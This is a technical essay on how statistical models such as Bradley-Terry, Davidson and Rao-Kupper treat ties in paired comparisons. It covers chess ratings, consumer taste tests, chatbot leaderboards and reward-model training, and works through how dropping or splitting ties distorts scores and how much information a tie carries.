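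Davidson tested his model on six brands of chocolate pudding. When tasters compared brands 1 and 2, 19 preferred the first, 22 preferred the second and 16 had no preference. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) refit these data in *Modelling rankings in R* with their PlackettLuce package. They estimate the logarithm of ν as −0.292, so ν is 0.75 and equally good puddings tie 27% of the time. The best and worst brands differ by only 0.38 in score, or odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the best, and the data give no clear evidence that any brand is better than the first.

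A Bayesian fit adds a prior, which is a probability distribution for the scores before any comparison. François Caron and Arnaud Doucet developed such methods for the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions in 2012. Yan (2014) reports in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* that they also showed Hunter's algorithms to be instances of expectation-maximization, a common technique for models with hidden variables. The hidden variables also make it possible to draw random samples of plausible scores, and the spread of these samples shows how uncertain the scores are.

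### When ties hold a sparse set of comparisons together

The Bradley-Terry model gives finite scores only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has an item that beat one in the other. Hunter proves that this condition plus at least one tie is enough for finite scores in both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. The tie is needed because without one, the best fit puts the tie parameter at its limit (θ = 1 for Rao-Kupper, ν = 0 for Davidson), which reduces either model to Bradley-Terry.

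Turner and colleagues note that the condition on wins is always sufficient, but is necessary only when there are no ties. Suppose item A beats item B once and ties with it once, and neither meets anyone else. In the Bradley-Terry model we could use only the win, and A's estimated advantage would be infinite. If many comparisons among other items have already fixed ν at about 1, Davidson's model gives a finite estimate, because an infinite advantage would make the tie impossible. A has 1.5 points out of 2, counting the tie as half a point, and A's expected score in the model equals this when A's worth is 5.3 times B's. The Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2 gives a ratio of 2.7.

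A tie can't keep the estimates finite if the data don't constrain the tie parameter. If the only data were two comparisons between A and B, one won by A and one tied, the best fit would be 50% wins for A, 50% ties and no losses. Davidson's model approaches this fit as λ_A/λ_B and ν increase together without limit, so the estimates are infinite.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a procedure for handling such cases in Davidson's model. It represents each item by two points in a network. A win adds three links from the winner's points to the loser's, while a tie adds one link in each direction. After adding every link that these imply, the procedure identifies the outcomes with a fitted probability of zero or one. The remaining probabilities have finite estimates, so an analyst doesn't have to discard the whole fit because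 one item never lost.

A more common remedy is to add a little artificial data. By default, the software of Turner and colleagues gives every item half a win and half a loss against an imaginary "ghost" item. This works like a prior that pulls all the worths toward each other. It has little effect when there are many real comparisons, but the amount added can matter when there are few. Yan shows that an earlier method, which added the same fraction of a win in each direction to every pair, could change the ranking. In an example with four items, the second and fourth swapped places when the fraction rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Yan instead adds the fraction only to pairs that have been compared. The estimates then exist exactly when the comparisons link all the items and include at least one tie. In the four-item example, this method gave the same ranking for every fraction tried, from 0.001 to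 2.

### Do ties depend only on the gap?

In both models, the tie probability depends only on the gap in strength between the items and is largest when they are equally strong. Outside these models, neither property always holds.

The order of presentation can affect the result. A taster may favor the first sample, and in chess the player with the white pieces moves first. Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1977 to include order effects by multiplying the worth of the first item by a factor γ. With ties added, the weights for the first item, the second item and a tie are γλ_i, λ_j and ν√(λ_i λ_j). Ties are most common when γλ_i = λ_j, which means the second item must be slightly better to make up for its disadvantage.

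*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) estimates the advantage of playing white from 24,888 games in US Open chess tournaments between 2006 and 2019. Between players of average strength, white's odds of winning a decisive game are about 1.2 to 1. Draws should therefore be most likely when black is slightly stronger, by about 0.18 on the log scale, or some 30 points on the usual chess rating scale. Labelers who compare chatbot answers may also favor the answer shown first, and showing each pair in both orders about equally often largely cancels the effect on the scores.

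Strong players also draw more often than weak ones do. Glickman first checks this without a paired-comparison model, using 19,453 tournament games between players whose ratings were no more than 200 points apart. Even after accounting for the difference in rating, the odds of a draw rose with the players' average rating. He suggests that stronger players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralizing each other's plans. He then changes the tie weight in Davidson's model. Write m for the average of the two scores:

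tie weight = exp(β₀ + (1 + β₁)m)

With β₁ = 0 this is Davidson's weight, since exp(m) = √(λ_i λ_j) and exp(β₀) = ν. A positive β₁ makes ties more common at higher levels of play. The odds of a win against a loss don't involve β₀ or β₁, so this part of Luce's axiom still holds. The white advantage may vary with m in the same way.

In the US Open data, β₁ is 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.14. Letting both the tie rate and the white advantage vary with level improves the deviance information criterion, a standard measure of fit, by 837 points over a version that fixes both. A difference of two or three points already counts as support. The evidence is much stronger for a varying tie rate than for a varying white advantage, whose interval runs from 0.000 to 0.074.

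The effect in those tournaments is modest, however. Without the white advantage, the fitted draw rate for evenly matched players rises from 24% when both have a score of 0 to 28% when both have a score of 2. Glickman gives 49% for the second figure, but that calculation omits the players' strength from the two win terms. The paper's own formula gives 28%.

In correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and may consult chess programs, draws become much more common as the players' strength increases. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, analyzes 392,658 games from the International Correspondence Chess Federation. About 95% of games between top players end in a draw. The best-fitting version of the model gives a draw rate of 42% for two players rated 1500 and 95% for two players rated 2500, and no single value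 of ν can give both rates.

In 2023 the federation adopted a rating system based on this model, with assumed draw rates of 60% and 80% instead of the best-fitting values. The best-fitting values would have pushed many strong players' ratings above 3000, which members would have found hard to believe, and would have changed top players' ratings too little after a draw.

Some competitors may also draw more often than others of the same strength. Butler and Whelan cite a 1990 study by Harry Joe that found this among chess players, and they describe a model in which each item has its own tie parameter and ν becomes √(ν_i ν_j). Wins plus half the ties is then no longer a sufficient statistic, so wins and ties have to be counted separately. In consumer tests and labeling work, tie rates could equally plausibly vary with the judge, since some people choose "no preference" more readily than others.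 If ties arise because items are incomparable, or because nobody could judge them, there is little reason to expect the tie rate to depend on the gap in strength.

### Ties among three or more items

A judge who sees three items may find two of them equally good and better than the third. Firth and colleagues extend Davidson's model to such cases under the name Davidson-Luce. Each possible set of joint winners gets a weight equal to the geometric mean of its members' worths, multiplied by a tie parameter for sets of that size. For items i, j and k, the weights are

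- λ_i, λ_j and λ_k for an outright winner
- ν₂√(λ_i λ_j), and likewise for the other two pairs, for a two-way tie
- ν₃(λ_i λ_j λ_k)^(1/3) for a three-way tie

If all three items have equal worth and both tie parameters are 1, the seven outcomes are equally likely. If the worths are instead 4, 1 and 1, the first item wins outright 32% of the time, and all three tie 13% of the time. When there is an outright winner, the odds among the three items are still 4 to 1 to 1.

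The scoring rule also carries over, with joint winners sharing the points equally. An outright win is worth six points, a two-way tie three points each and a three-way tie two points each. Firth and colleagues illustrate this with a small tournament of four players who meet three at a time. B wins one contest alone, A and C tie for first in another, B and D tie in a third, and A, B and C all tie in the last. B scores 11 points, A and C score 5 each, and D scores 3. These totals match the model's expected points.

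For a full ranking, the model treats each place as a new choice among the remaining items. This suits data from labelers who rank several answers at once, as InstructGPT's labelers did. The number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of items. Nine answers allow 511 possible sets of winners for first place alone, so the software of Turner and colleagues lets analysts ignore ties larger than any in the data.

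### Data that could tell the two models apart

Many data sets can't distinguish Rao and Kupper's threshold from Davidson's third option. In the pudding test all the brands were close, and ν = 0.75 implies a tie rate of about 27% for every pair, so the data contain almost no information about how the tie rate falls as the gap between brands grows. Yan fits both models to the National Football League's 2008 season, which had a single tie, and the fitted worths differ by at most 0.11. The ribbon test has larger gaps, but Agresti finds that both kinds of ordinal regression fit its seven-level answers well. His measure of misfit is 49.8 for the kind that includes the Rao-Kupper model and 48.2 for the kind that includes Davidson's. A correct model would normally give about 53.

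A more direct check, which requires no fitted worths, uses the relation between the win, loss and tie rates. For any pair, the tie rate equals ν times the square root of win rate × loss rate under Davidson's model, and (θ² − 1) times the product under the Rao-Kupper model. If we plot the logarithm of the tie rate against the logarithm of the product, with one point per pair, the points should fall on a line with slope 1/2 under Davidson's model and slope 1 under the Rao-Kupper model.

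Telling the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models apart takes many comparisons per pair. If we reduce the ribbon data to wins, ties and losses, estimates from single pairs range from 0.20 to 0.76 for Davidson's ν and from 0.6 to 3.5 for Rao-Kupper's θ² − 1. With 30 comparisons per pair, most of that spread could be chance. Suppose equally matched items tie a third of the time, and one item wins six times as often as it loses against another. The Rao-Kupper model then predicts 22% ties and Davidson's predicts 26%. Separating these predictions by two standard errors takes more than 500 comparisons of that one pair. If the item wins 17.5 times as often as it loses, the predictions are 12% and 18%, and about 120 comparisons are enough, so lopsided pairs are the most useful for distinguishing the models.

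Another check is to compare the odds across a chain of items. If, among decisive outcomes, A beats B at 6 to 1 and B beats C at 6 to 1, Davidson's model implies that A beats C at 36 to 1, while the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2 implies odds of only about 29 to 1.

An experiment could test the difference more cleanly by giving the same pairs to two groups of judges and allowing only one group to report ties. Davidson's model predicts the same odds of a win against a loss in both groups. The Rao-Kupper model predicts more lopsided odds where ties are allowed, because judges report close calls as ties. With worths of 4 and 1 and θ = 2, the odds would be 6 to 1 with the tie option and 4 to 1 without it. Detecting this difference on a single pair takes about 400 judges in each group, or fewer per pair if the experiment combines several pairs. Making the tie option more inviting would raise θ and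 widen the difference. At θ = 4, the odds with the option would be 8.5 to 1.

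## What happens to the scores when ties are dropped, split or broken at random?

Most software for training reward models and ranking chatbots fits the plain Bradley-Terry model, so analysts whose data include ties change the data before fitting. They can drop the ties, count each tie as half a win for each item (half-win coding), or pick a winner for each tie at random.

The pair with worths 4 and 1 shows what each treatment does. In both classical models, these worths mean that the stronger item would win at odds of 4 to 1 if ties were impossible, so a good treatment should recover 4 to 1. With ν = 1, Davidson's model gives wins, ties and losses in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. With θ = 2, the Rao-Kupper model gives 6 : 2 : 1. A Bradley-Terry fit to a large number of comparisons then produces these odds:

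| Treatment of ties | If Davidson's model is true | If the Rao-Kupper model is true |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 4 : 1 | 6 : 1 |
| Half a win each | 5 : 2 | 7 : 2 |
| Coin flip | 5 : 2 on average | 7 : 2 on average |

Dropping ties is exactly right under Davidson's model and exaggerates the gap under the Rao-Kupper model. Half-win coding shrinks the gap under both.

Half-win coding comes in different forms. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), an earlier chatbot ranking added half of the table of ties to the table of wins. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) instead enters every comparison twice, once from each side, so a decisive outcome becomes two records of the same win and a tie becomes one win for each item. Both methods give the same fitted scores, but treating the doubled records as independent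 makes the standard errors too small by a factor of √2. Entering ties twice but decisive outcomes only once would wrongly double the weight of the ties, lowering the Davidson odds in the table from 5 : 2 to 2 : 1.

Breaking ties with a coin flip gives the same average result as counting each tie as half a win for each item, but it adds noise. If two evenly matched items tie a third of the time, the variance of one comparison's result is 1/6 with half wins and 1/4 with coin flips. An analyst who flips coins therefore needs one and a half times as many comparisons for the same precision. The scores also depend on the flips, so two analysts with the same data will get different scores if their flips differ.

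### How far the scores move

Whatever the true model is, counting each tie as half a win brings a pair's win rate closer to 1/2 than dropping ties does. Let W, T and L be the shares of wins, ties and losses. After dropping ties, the win rate differs from 1/2 by (W − L) / (2(W + L)). With half-win coding it differs by (W − L)/2, which is the first margin multiplied by 1 − T, so the margin shrinks by a larger proportion when ties are more common.

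Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, compared dropping ties with counting them as half wins, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two chatbots. The 10th-percentile margin between pairs of chatbots, where the two are hard to separate, was 0.133 without ties and 0.105 with half wins. The ratio of 0.79 implies a tie rate of about 21%, the same as the median Lee reports for close pairs. Across all pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was only 11.4%.

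Dropping ties and counting them as half wins are almost equally good at detecting which chatbot is better, and differ mainly in how large they make the gap look. Lee calculates that a 90% chance of detecting the gap takes 186 votes at the larger margin, where ties are dropped, and 300 at the smaller one, where they are split. But the 186 votes must all be decisive, and at a tie rate of 21% it takes about 235 votes to collect them. The 300 comes from a formula that depends only on the margin and so treats half wins as if they varied as much as coin flips. Using their true variance lowers the number to about 237.

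How much dropping ties distorts the gap between two scores depends on the model. Under Davidson's model, the odds among decisive outcomes are λ_i/λ_j, so dropping ties leaves the log-odds unbiased for any ν. The same is true in Glickman's extension, where strong players tie more often than weak ones.

Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties gives

log-odds = d + log((θλ_i + λ_j) / (λ_i + θλ_j))

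The extra term is zero for an even match and grows with d, but never exceeds log θ. Its slope at any d equals the probability of a tie at that gap. That probability is highest for even matches, where it equals t, so the fitted log-odds must lie between d and (1 + t)d. Since t is less than one, dropping ties stretches the log-odds by a factor between one and two. In the example the factor is log 6 / log 4, or 1.29.

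For small gaps, each treatment multiplies the true strength difference by a simple factor:

| Treatment of ties | Davidson | Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 1 | 1 + t |
| Half a win each, or coin flip | 1 − t | 1 − t² |

At a tie rate of one third, dropping ties gives estimates that are either correct or 33% too high, depending on the model, and counting each tie as half a win for each side gives estimates that are either 33% or 11% too low. Neither method is safe unless you know which model is closer to the truth, and most data sets aren't enough to tell.

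When two items are far apart in strength, the effect of counting a tie as half a win for each depends on the model. Under the Rao-Kupper model, this coding lowers the log-odds by at most a fixed amount. Under Davidson's model, the loss grows without limit as the gap widens, because even lopsided pairs sometimes tie and each tie gives the weaker item half a win. With ν = 1, true odds of 100 to 1 become 17.5 to 1.

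In correspondence chess, an extreme case, top players draw about 95% of their games. Under a Davidson-type model, counting those draws as half wins would shrink a small gap between two such players to about 5% of its size. For two players rated 1500, who draw 42% of the time, the gap would shrink only to 58%. Glickman reports that the federation's old rating system, which counted draws as half wins, rarely produced informative rating changes after a draw.

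### When judges have to choose

Many data sets contain no ties because the labeling form didn't allow them. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, ask what fitting a Bradley-Terry model to such labels yields if the judges follow the Rao-Kupper model. They imagine that each judge first picks one of the two answers or reports a tie, and that a judge who reports a tie must then name a winner. Their key assumption is that these judges pick either answer with equal probability.

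The labels then have the same distribution as ties broken by coin flips, so with enough data the Bradley-Terry fit gives i a win probability of P(i wins) + ½P(tie). Substituting the Rao-Kupper formulas and simplifying gives

fitted odds = (λ_i/λ_j) · (2θλ_i + (1 + θ²)λ_j) / ((1 + θ²)λ_i + 2θλ_j)

On the log scale, with d̂ for the fitted strength difference, this is their theorem:

d̂ = d + log((2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)))

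The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so the fit understates every gap. Its size never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which it approaches when the items are very unequal. For worths 4 and 1 with θ = 2, the fitted odds are 4 × 21/24 = 3.5, which matches the 7 : 2 in the table. The bias is −0.13, within the bound of log(5/4), or 0.22.

How serious this error is depends on θ. A true gap of 1 appears as 0.90 at θ = 2 and as 0.58 at θ = 5, a value Liu, Ge and Zhu also study. At θ = 5, however, judges call two equally good answers a tie two-thirds of the time.

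The coin-flip assumption matters even more. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge who reports a tie still has an impression that favors one item, but too weakly to cross the threshold. If a judge who has to choose follows that impression, the stronger item in the example wins 60% of the would-be ties, the overall odds are 4 to 1, and there is no bias. Under Luce's axiom, which Davidson's model assumes, the stronger item would win 80% of them. The theorem covers the case where a forced choice gives no information about the judge's preference. Researchers could test this by asking people who report a tie to choose anyway and counting how often the better item wins. About 100 such answers would separate 60% from 50% by two standard errors.

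In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that a training label of 0.5 for ties is unbiased. They define the target as the share of the population that prefers the first answer, and assume that the average label equals this share. If 80% prefer the first answer, judges might report 60% wins and 40% ties, which gives an average label of 0.8. They prove that under this assumption the expected loss is the same as with ordinary win-or-lose labels, and that the finer labels tighten a standard bound on how far a model can overfit.

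If the population's preference means what people would choose when forced to, this assumption also requires that would-be ties split evenly between the two answers. The two papers differ in the quantity they aim to measure. In the example, with coin-flipping judges, 7/9 of forced choices favor the stronger answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues treat 7/9 as the correct value, while Liu, Ge and Zhu treat it as a distorted measure of a strength difference that corresponds to 4/5. If judges instead lean toward the stronger answer when forced to choose, the 0.5 label is biased by both standards.

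Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for data without ties. At each training step, it computes the bias for the current reward gap and adjusts the gap before putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss. A model with the true gap of 1.39 should predict the 7/9 wins in the labels, so the correction lowers the number inside σ from 1.39 to 1.25. The model then has to separate the two answers further to reach the same loss, so the correction acts as a margin in the machine-learning sense.

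The published algorithm, however, subtracts the bias. The bias is negative when the chosen answer scores higher, so subtracting it raises the number inside σ and the model stops sooner. On the example pair, the algorithm as published would settle at odds of about 3.1, further from 4 than the uncorrected 3.5. Adding the bias, evaluated at the model's own margin, gives the intended result. The user must also supply θ, which is hard to estimate from data without ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu report better language models with their correction, but we can't tell from those results whether it recovers the true gaps.

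### The model behind the half win

Half-win coding looks like a convenient fudge, but it is exact maximum likelihood for a particular model of ties. In the Bradley-Terry likelihood, a win for i contributes σ(d), a loss contributes σ(−d), and a tie coded as half of each contributes √(σ(d)σ(−d)). These three terms add up to more than one, so they aren't probabilities. Squaring the whole likelihood doesn't move its maximum, and neither does multiplying each tie's contribution by a constant. Squaring everything and doubling the tie term gives

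P(i wins) = σ(d)²

P(j wins) = σ(−d)²

P(tie) = 2σ(d)σ(−d)

These add up to (σ(d) + σ(−d))², which is one. Their ratio is e^(2d) : 1 : 2e^d, which is Davidson's model with ν = 2 and a strength difference of 2d. An analyst who uses half-win coding is therefore fitting Davidson's model with ν fixed at 2 and reporting every score at half its size. This is Edwards's special case of two hidden contests, in which evenly matched items tie half the time and a half win means winning one of the two contests.

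If the true ν is 1, the assumption makes the predictions inaccurate. For the pair with worths 4 and 1, half-win coding gives fitted odds of 5 to 2, and the implied model predicts 51% wins, 41% ties and 8% losses, while the true rates are 57%, 29% and 14%.

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, found the same hidden assumption in the formula that Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. After each game, a player's rating changes by

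K × (score − expected score)

where the score is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, K sets the size of the step, and the expected score is σ(d) in suitable units. A player with an expected score of 0.8 gains 0.2K for a win, loses 0.3K for a draw and loses 0.8K for a defeat. Elo gave no probability for a draw. Szczecinski and Djebbi show that each update is a small step uphill on the likelihood of the squared model above, so the formula assumes that equal players draw half their games.

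Their remedy changes only the expected score, which becomes P(i wins) + ½P(tie) under Davidson's model, with an adjustable tie parameter ν. For worths 4 and 1 and ν = 1, the stronger player's expected score is 5/7 instead of 4/5, so a draw lowers that player's rating by 0.21K instead of 0.3K.

They tested this on ten seasons of English Premier League football, where about a quarter of games end in a draw and ν should be about 0.7. Predicting results with ν = 2 worked poorly. Ordinary Elo ratings, with ν = 1 used only for prediction, had an average logarithmic score of 0.98 (lower is better), compared with 0.97 for ratings fitted and used with ν = 0.7 and 0.95 for bookmakers' odds. Most of the harm came from using the hidden model's probabilities as predictions, and very little came from the ratings themselves.

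Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, recommends this separation in general, with one model for the ranking and another, fitted afterwards, for the predictions. He also proves that a rule of this kind matches an exact likelihood only if its scores are evenly spaced. A five-level scale with labels 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 corresponds to a model in which equal items get the middle answer 37.5% of the time and each extreme answer about 6% of the time. No such model exists for the labels 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which Liu, Pan and colleagues use in their experiments. Their method doesn't need one, since it relies on the average label being right, but a developer can't interpret its loss as a likelihood.

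### Where the distortion matters

Language-model training depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note that ideal DPO training takes the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor, which is the odds of preferring the first answer raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, true odds of 4 to 1 give the factor of about a million mentioned earlier. Dropping ties raises it to 60 million under the Rao-Kupper model, and counting each tie as half a win lowers it to about 9,500 under Davidson's model.

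Part of this difference is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same factor c has the same effect as replacing β with β/c, and developers usually tune β anyway. Under Davidson's model with a tie rate of one third, half-win coding makes β = 0.1 act like 0.15 for small gaps. Tuning can't fix the part of the distortion that varies between pairs, because the same β applies to all of them. For example, if judges tie more often on some kinds of prompt, half-win coding weakens rewards most on those prompts.

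After half-win coding, σ(d̂) estimates an expected score, with ties counted as half, rather than the chance of a win. In the Davidson example, this score is 71% for the stronger item, which wins 57% of all comparisons and 80% of the decisive ones. Butler and Whelan accept half-win coding for estimating strengths but not for estimating probabilities.

The order of the items depends much less on how ties are handled than the scores do. If every pair meets equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit that counts each tie as half a win ranks the items by points, just as Davidson's model does. With enough data, this ranking is correct under either classical model, because a stronger item has a higher expected score against every opponent.

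When schedules differ, the distortion can affect the order, though usually not by much. Suppose Davidson's model holds with ν = 1, A has four times the worth of B, and B has four times the worth of C. Half-win coding gives odds of 2.5 for A against B and for B against C, which together imply 6.25 for A against C, while direct comparisons would give 6. Inconsistencies this small could reorder only nearly equal items.

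Dropping ties can change the ranking even in a balanced design, because it leaves some pairs with fewer comparisons than others. Suppose each pair among A, B and C is compared ten times. A and B each win five of their comparisons with each other. Against C, A has four wins, five ties and one loss, while B has seven wins and three losses. If a tie counts as half a point, B has 12 points and A has 11.5, so half-win coding and Davidson's model both rank B first. Without the ties, A's record against C is 4 to 1 and B's is 7 to 3, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first.

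## How much information does a tie carry?

Whoever designs a labeling form has to decide whether to allow ties. A tie button leaves fewer wins and losses from the same number of comparisons, but without one, some of the recorded wins may be little better than guesses. We can compare the two forms by their Fisher information about the strength difference d. For two evenly matched items, a forced choice that follows the Bradley-Terry model provides 0.25 units, so the tie button helps if it raises that figure.

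### An even match

Take the Rao-Kupper model, and suppose we already know the threshold α. Two equally strong items each win with probability (1 − t)/2. Since P(i wins) = σ(d − α), the slope of the log-probability after a win is 1 − P(i wins), which equals (1 + t)/2 when d = 0. After a loss it is −(1 + t)/2. After a tie it is P(j wins) − P(i wins), which is zero for an even match. Averaging the squared slopes gives

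information = (1 − t) · ((1 + t)/2)² + t · 0² = (1 − t)(1 + t)²/4

The tie itself adds no information here because it favors neither item. The gain comes from the wins, which are more informative because a judge now names a winner only when the perceived difference exceeds α. A small true advantage therefore moves the log-odds among decisive outcomes 1 + t times as far as it moves the log-odds of forced choices. The formula squares that factor, then multiplies by 1 − t because only that share of comparisons is decisive.

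| Tie rate t | Information compared with a forced choice |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 1/3 | 1.19 |
| 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 |

A tie button increases information the most when the tie rate t is one third, by a factor of 32/27, or about 19%. The gain falls to zero when (1 − t)(1 + t)² = 1, which simplifies to t² + t = 1 and gives t ≈ 0.618. Above that rate, the tie button reduces the information. If the model held for closely matched chatbots in Chatbot Arena, their 21% tie rate would give a gain of about 16%.

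These figures depend on the shape of the noise more than most results about ties do. With normal noise, as in Glenn and David's model, the same calculation gives a maximum gain of 27% at a tie rate of 46%, and the break-even point rises to about 78%.

Assuming a known threshold does little harm when matches are even, because raising α makes wins and losses rarer by the same amount, so an error in α doesn't bias the estimate of d. All comparisons also share a single threshold. For a model with normal noise, Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, compute it directly from the overall shares of wins, ties and losses. The logistic equivalent is θ = (1 + t)/(1 − t), where t is the overall tie rate. If many pairs are lopsided, t is lower than the tie rate for even matches, and this shortcut sets the threshold too low.

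### What would the judge have done without the button?

The 19% gain assumes that a judge who has no tie button follows the faint impression that would otherwise have led to a tie. If the judge guesses instead, the forced answers are worth less. Each item then gets half of the would-be ties, and near d = 0 the probability that i wins rises with slope (1 − t²)/4 instead of 1/4. Dividing the squared slope by the variance of a fair coin toss, which is 1/4, gives

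information from forced guesses = (1 − t²)²/4

Recording ties gives 1/(1 − t) times as much information as making judges guess, or 1.5 times as much at a tie rate of one third. Counting ties as half wins has the same advantage over breaking them with coin flips, because a judge who guesses is in effect flipping a coin.

Under Davidson's model, removing the tie option doesn't change a judge's odds of favoring the better item over the worse one, so each answer that would have been a tie becomes an ordinary informative answer. In an even match, offering the tie option reduces the information from 1/4 to (1 − t)/4, where t is the probability of a tie.

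| What a forced judge does with a would-be tie | Information with the tie button, relative to without | At t = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 1/(1 − t) | 1.50 |
| Follows a faint impression (Rao-Kupper) | (1 − t)(1 + t)² | 1.19 |
| Chooses at the usual odds (Davidson) | 1 − t | 0.67 |

To estimate the gap between two evenly matched items with a standard error of 0.1, a form with a tie button needs about 340 comparisons under the Rao-Kupper model with t = 1/3. A forced-choice form needs 400 if judges follow their impressions on pairs they would have called ties, and about 510 if they guess on those pairs.

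Which row applies depends on why judges tie. The last row applies to a judge who clicks "tie" to save effort but could have picked the better answer as reliably as anyone else, and one of the other rows applies to a judge who can't tell two summaries apart. Real judges probably tie for both reasons. Suppose that judges who are forced to choose guess on a share g of their would-be ties and follow a faint impression on the rest. The information from a forced choice is then (1 − gt²)²/4, and even at a tie rate of 80%, forcing a choice yields more information than allowing ties only if g is below about 0.3.

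People also guess when a tie button is available, as the tests with identical potato chips showed. If they report only some of their ties and guess on the others, the advantage over forced guessing is still 1/(1 − t), where t is now the fraction of comparisons they report as ties.

### Putting the two models on one scale

At a tie rate t of one third, an even match provides 0.296 units of information under the Rao-Kupper model and 0.167 under Davidson's. The figures differ because the two models measure d on different scales, not because ties are more useful under Rao-Kupper. Near an even match, the log-odds among decisive outcomes are (1 + t)d under Rao-Kupper and d under Davidson. The same record of wins, ties and losses therefore gives an estimate of d that is smaller by a factor of 1 + t under Rao-Kupper, with a standard error smaller by the same factor. Since information is one over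 the squared standard error, the Rao-Kupper figure is exactly (1 + t)² times Davidson's (1 − t)/4.

In a real example, Agresti fits three models to the same answers about the typewriter ribbons, and the evidence about the best ribbon is nearly equal under all three. Its score is 5.9, 6.3 or 6.4 times its standard error, depending on the model. The standard error itself is 0.046, 0.079 or 0.138, but this threefold range doesn't reflect a threefold difference in precision, because the scores differ in scale by about as much. The gap between the best and worst ribbon is 0.61, 1.10 or 1.94.

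Testing whether all the items are equally good avoids the problem because the units cancel. Bradley reports that Davidson found his own test of equal preference and Rao and Kupper's to be asymptotically equivalent, so with many comparisons they detect small differences equally well. *Locally Asymptotically Most Stringent Tests for Paired Comparison Experiments* (1974) derives another test for each model, designed to minimize the worst shortfall in power when the items differ only slightly. It finds that these tests have the same large-sample efficiency as the ordinary likelihood-ratio tests.

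So an analyst who already has the data can use either model to look for small differences. The choice of model matters when designing the form, because the models make different predictions about how the same judges would have answered without a tie button.

### Ties in the sign test

With only two items, the sign test can be used to test for equal preference by checking whether one item's wins outnumber the other's by more than chance would explain. Dixon and Mood proposed in 1946 counting half of the ties for each item, while Dixon and Massey advised in 1951 leaving ties out. Hemelrijk (1952), in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, proved that leaving ties out gives the more powerful test, and that the advantage grows with the probability of a tie.

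Yet in Lee's calculation for chatbots, dropping and splitting ties were almost equally good at detecting a difference. Suppose one item has 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses. Without the ties, it won 40 of 60, which is 2.6 standard deviations from an even split. With the ties split, it counts as winning 60 of 100, or 2.0 standard deviations if we treat the record as 100 coin tosses. The p-values are about 0.01 and 0.06, so only the test without ties would reject equality at the usual 5% level.

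However, the split record is also 2.6 standard deviations from even when measured with the true spread of half wins, which is smaller. The rule that Hemelrijk criticized loses power because it takes its cutoff from the binomial distribution for all 100 comparisons, as if none had tied. An analyst who splits ties can avoid this loss by computing the variance correctly.

Breaking ties at random causes a loss that no correction can undo. Putter showed in *The Treatment of Ties in Some Nonparametric Tests* (1955) that random tie-breaking reduces both the power and the large-sample efficiency of the one-sided sign test. He found a similar loss in efficiency for the Wilcoxon test, which also uses the sizes of the differences.

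Bradley adds that how to treat ties depends on the purpose of the experiment. Dropping them may be best for testing whether two products are equally liked, but a company that wants to predict market share can't ignore the customers who don't care which one they buy.

### When one item is stronger

Away from an even match, a tie does carry information, because it suggests that the gap is small. Take worths 4 and 1 with ν = 1 in Davidson's model. The slope after each outcome is the stronger item's points minus its expected points of 5/7. It is 2/7 after a win, −3/14 after a tie and −5/7 after a loss, so a tie pulls the estimated gap down, though much less than a loss does. Averaging the squares gives

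(4/7)(2/7)² + (2/7)(3/14)² + (1/7)(5/7)² = 0.133

Without the ties, 5/7 of the comparisons remain, each worth 0.16, for an average of 0.114. Keeping the ties therefore adds about 16%.

This gain depends on knowing ν from elsewhere. If the analyst must estimate ν from the same pair, the information about d drops back to exactly 0.114. This formalizes H. A. David's complaint that ties between two isolated items don't affect Davidson's estimate. In a larger data set, the analyst can estimate ν from the other pairs. When the record of draws is incomplete, Edwards suggests taking the draw parameter from related, more complete data, and the same approach could help here.

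Ties carry more information under the Rao-Kupper model, where they become rare more quickly as the gap grows. With the same worths and a known θ of 2, the slope after a tie is −5/9, compared with −8/9 after a loss. A comparison then provides 0.230 units of information if ties are kept and 0.142 if they are discarded. A forced choice that follows the judge's impression provides 0.16. Even if θ must be estimated from the same pair, keeping the ties provides 0.187. The tie button can therefore be worth considerably more than 19% for an uneven pair, provided the threshold model is right and judges apply the same threshold to easy and hard comparisons.

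### How much could a finer scale add?

Allowing ties recovers some of the information lost when judges reduce an impression to a single choice. With logistic noise, a judge who could report the exact size of the perceived difference would provide 1/3 of a unit of information per comparison, however far apart the two items are. When the items are evenly matched, a forced choice captures 75% of that information, and allowing ties raises this to 89% at the best tie rate.

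With normal noise, a forced choice captures only 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the measured difference. Bradley gives the same figure for the large-sample efficiency of paired comparisons relative to an analysis of measured responses. He notes that this figure is somewhat academic, because people use paired comparisons mostly when they have no measurement scale.

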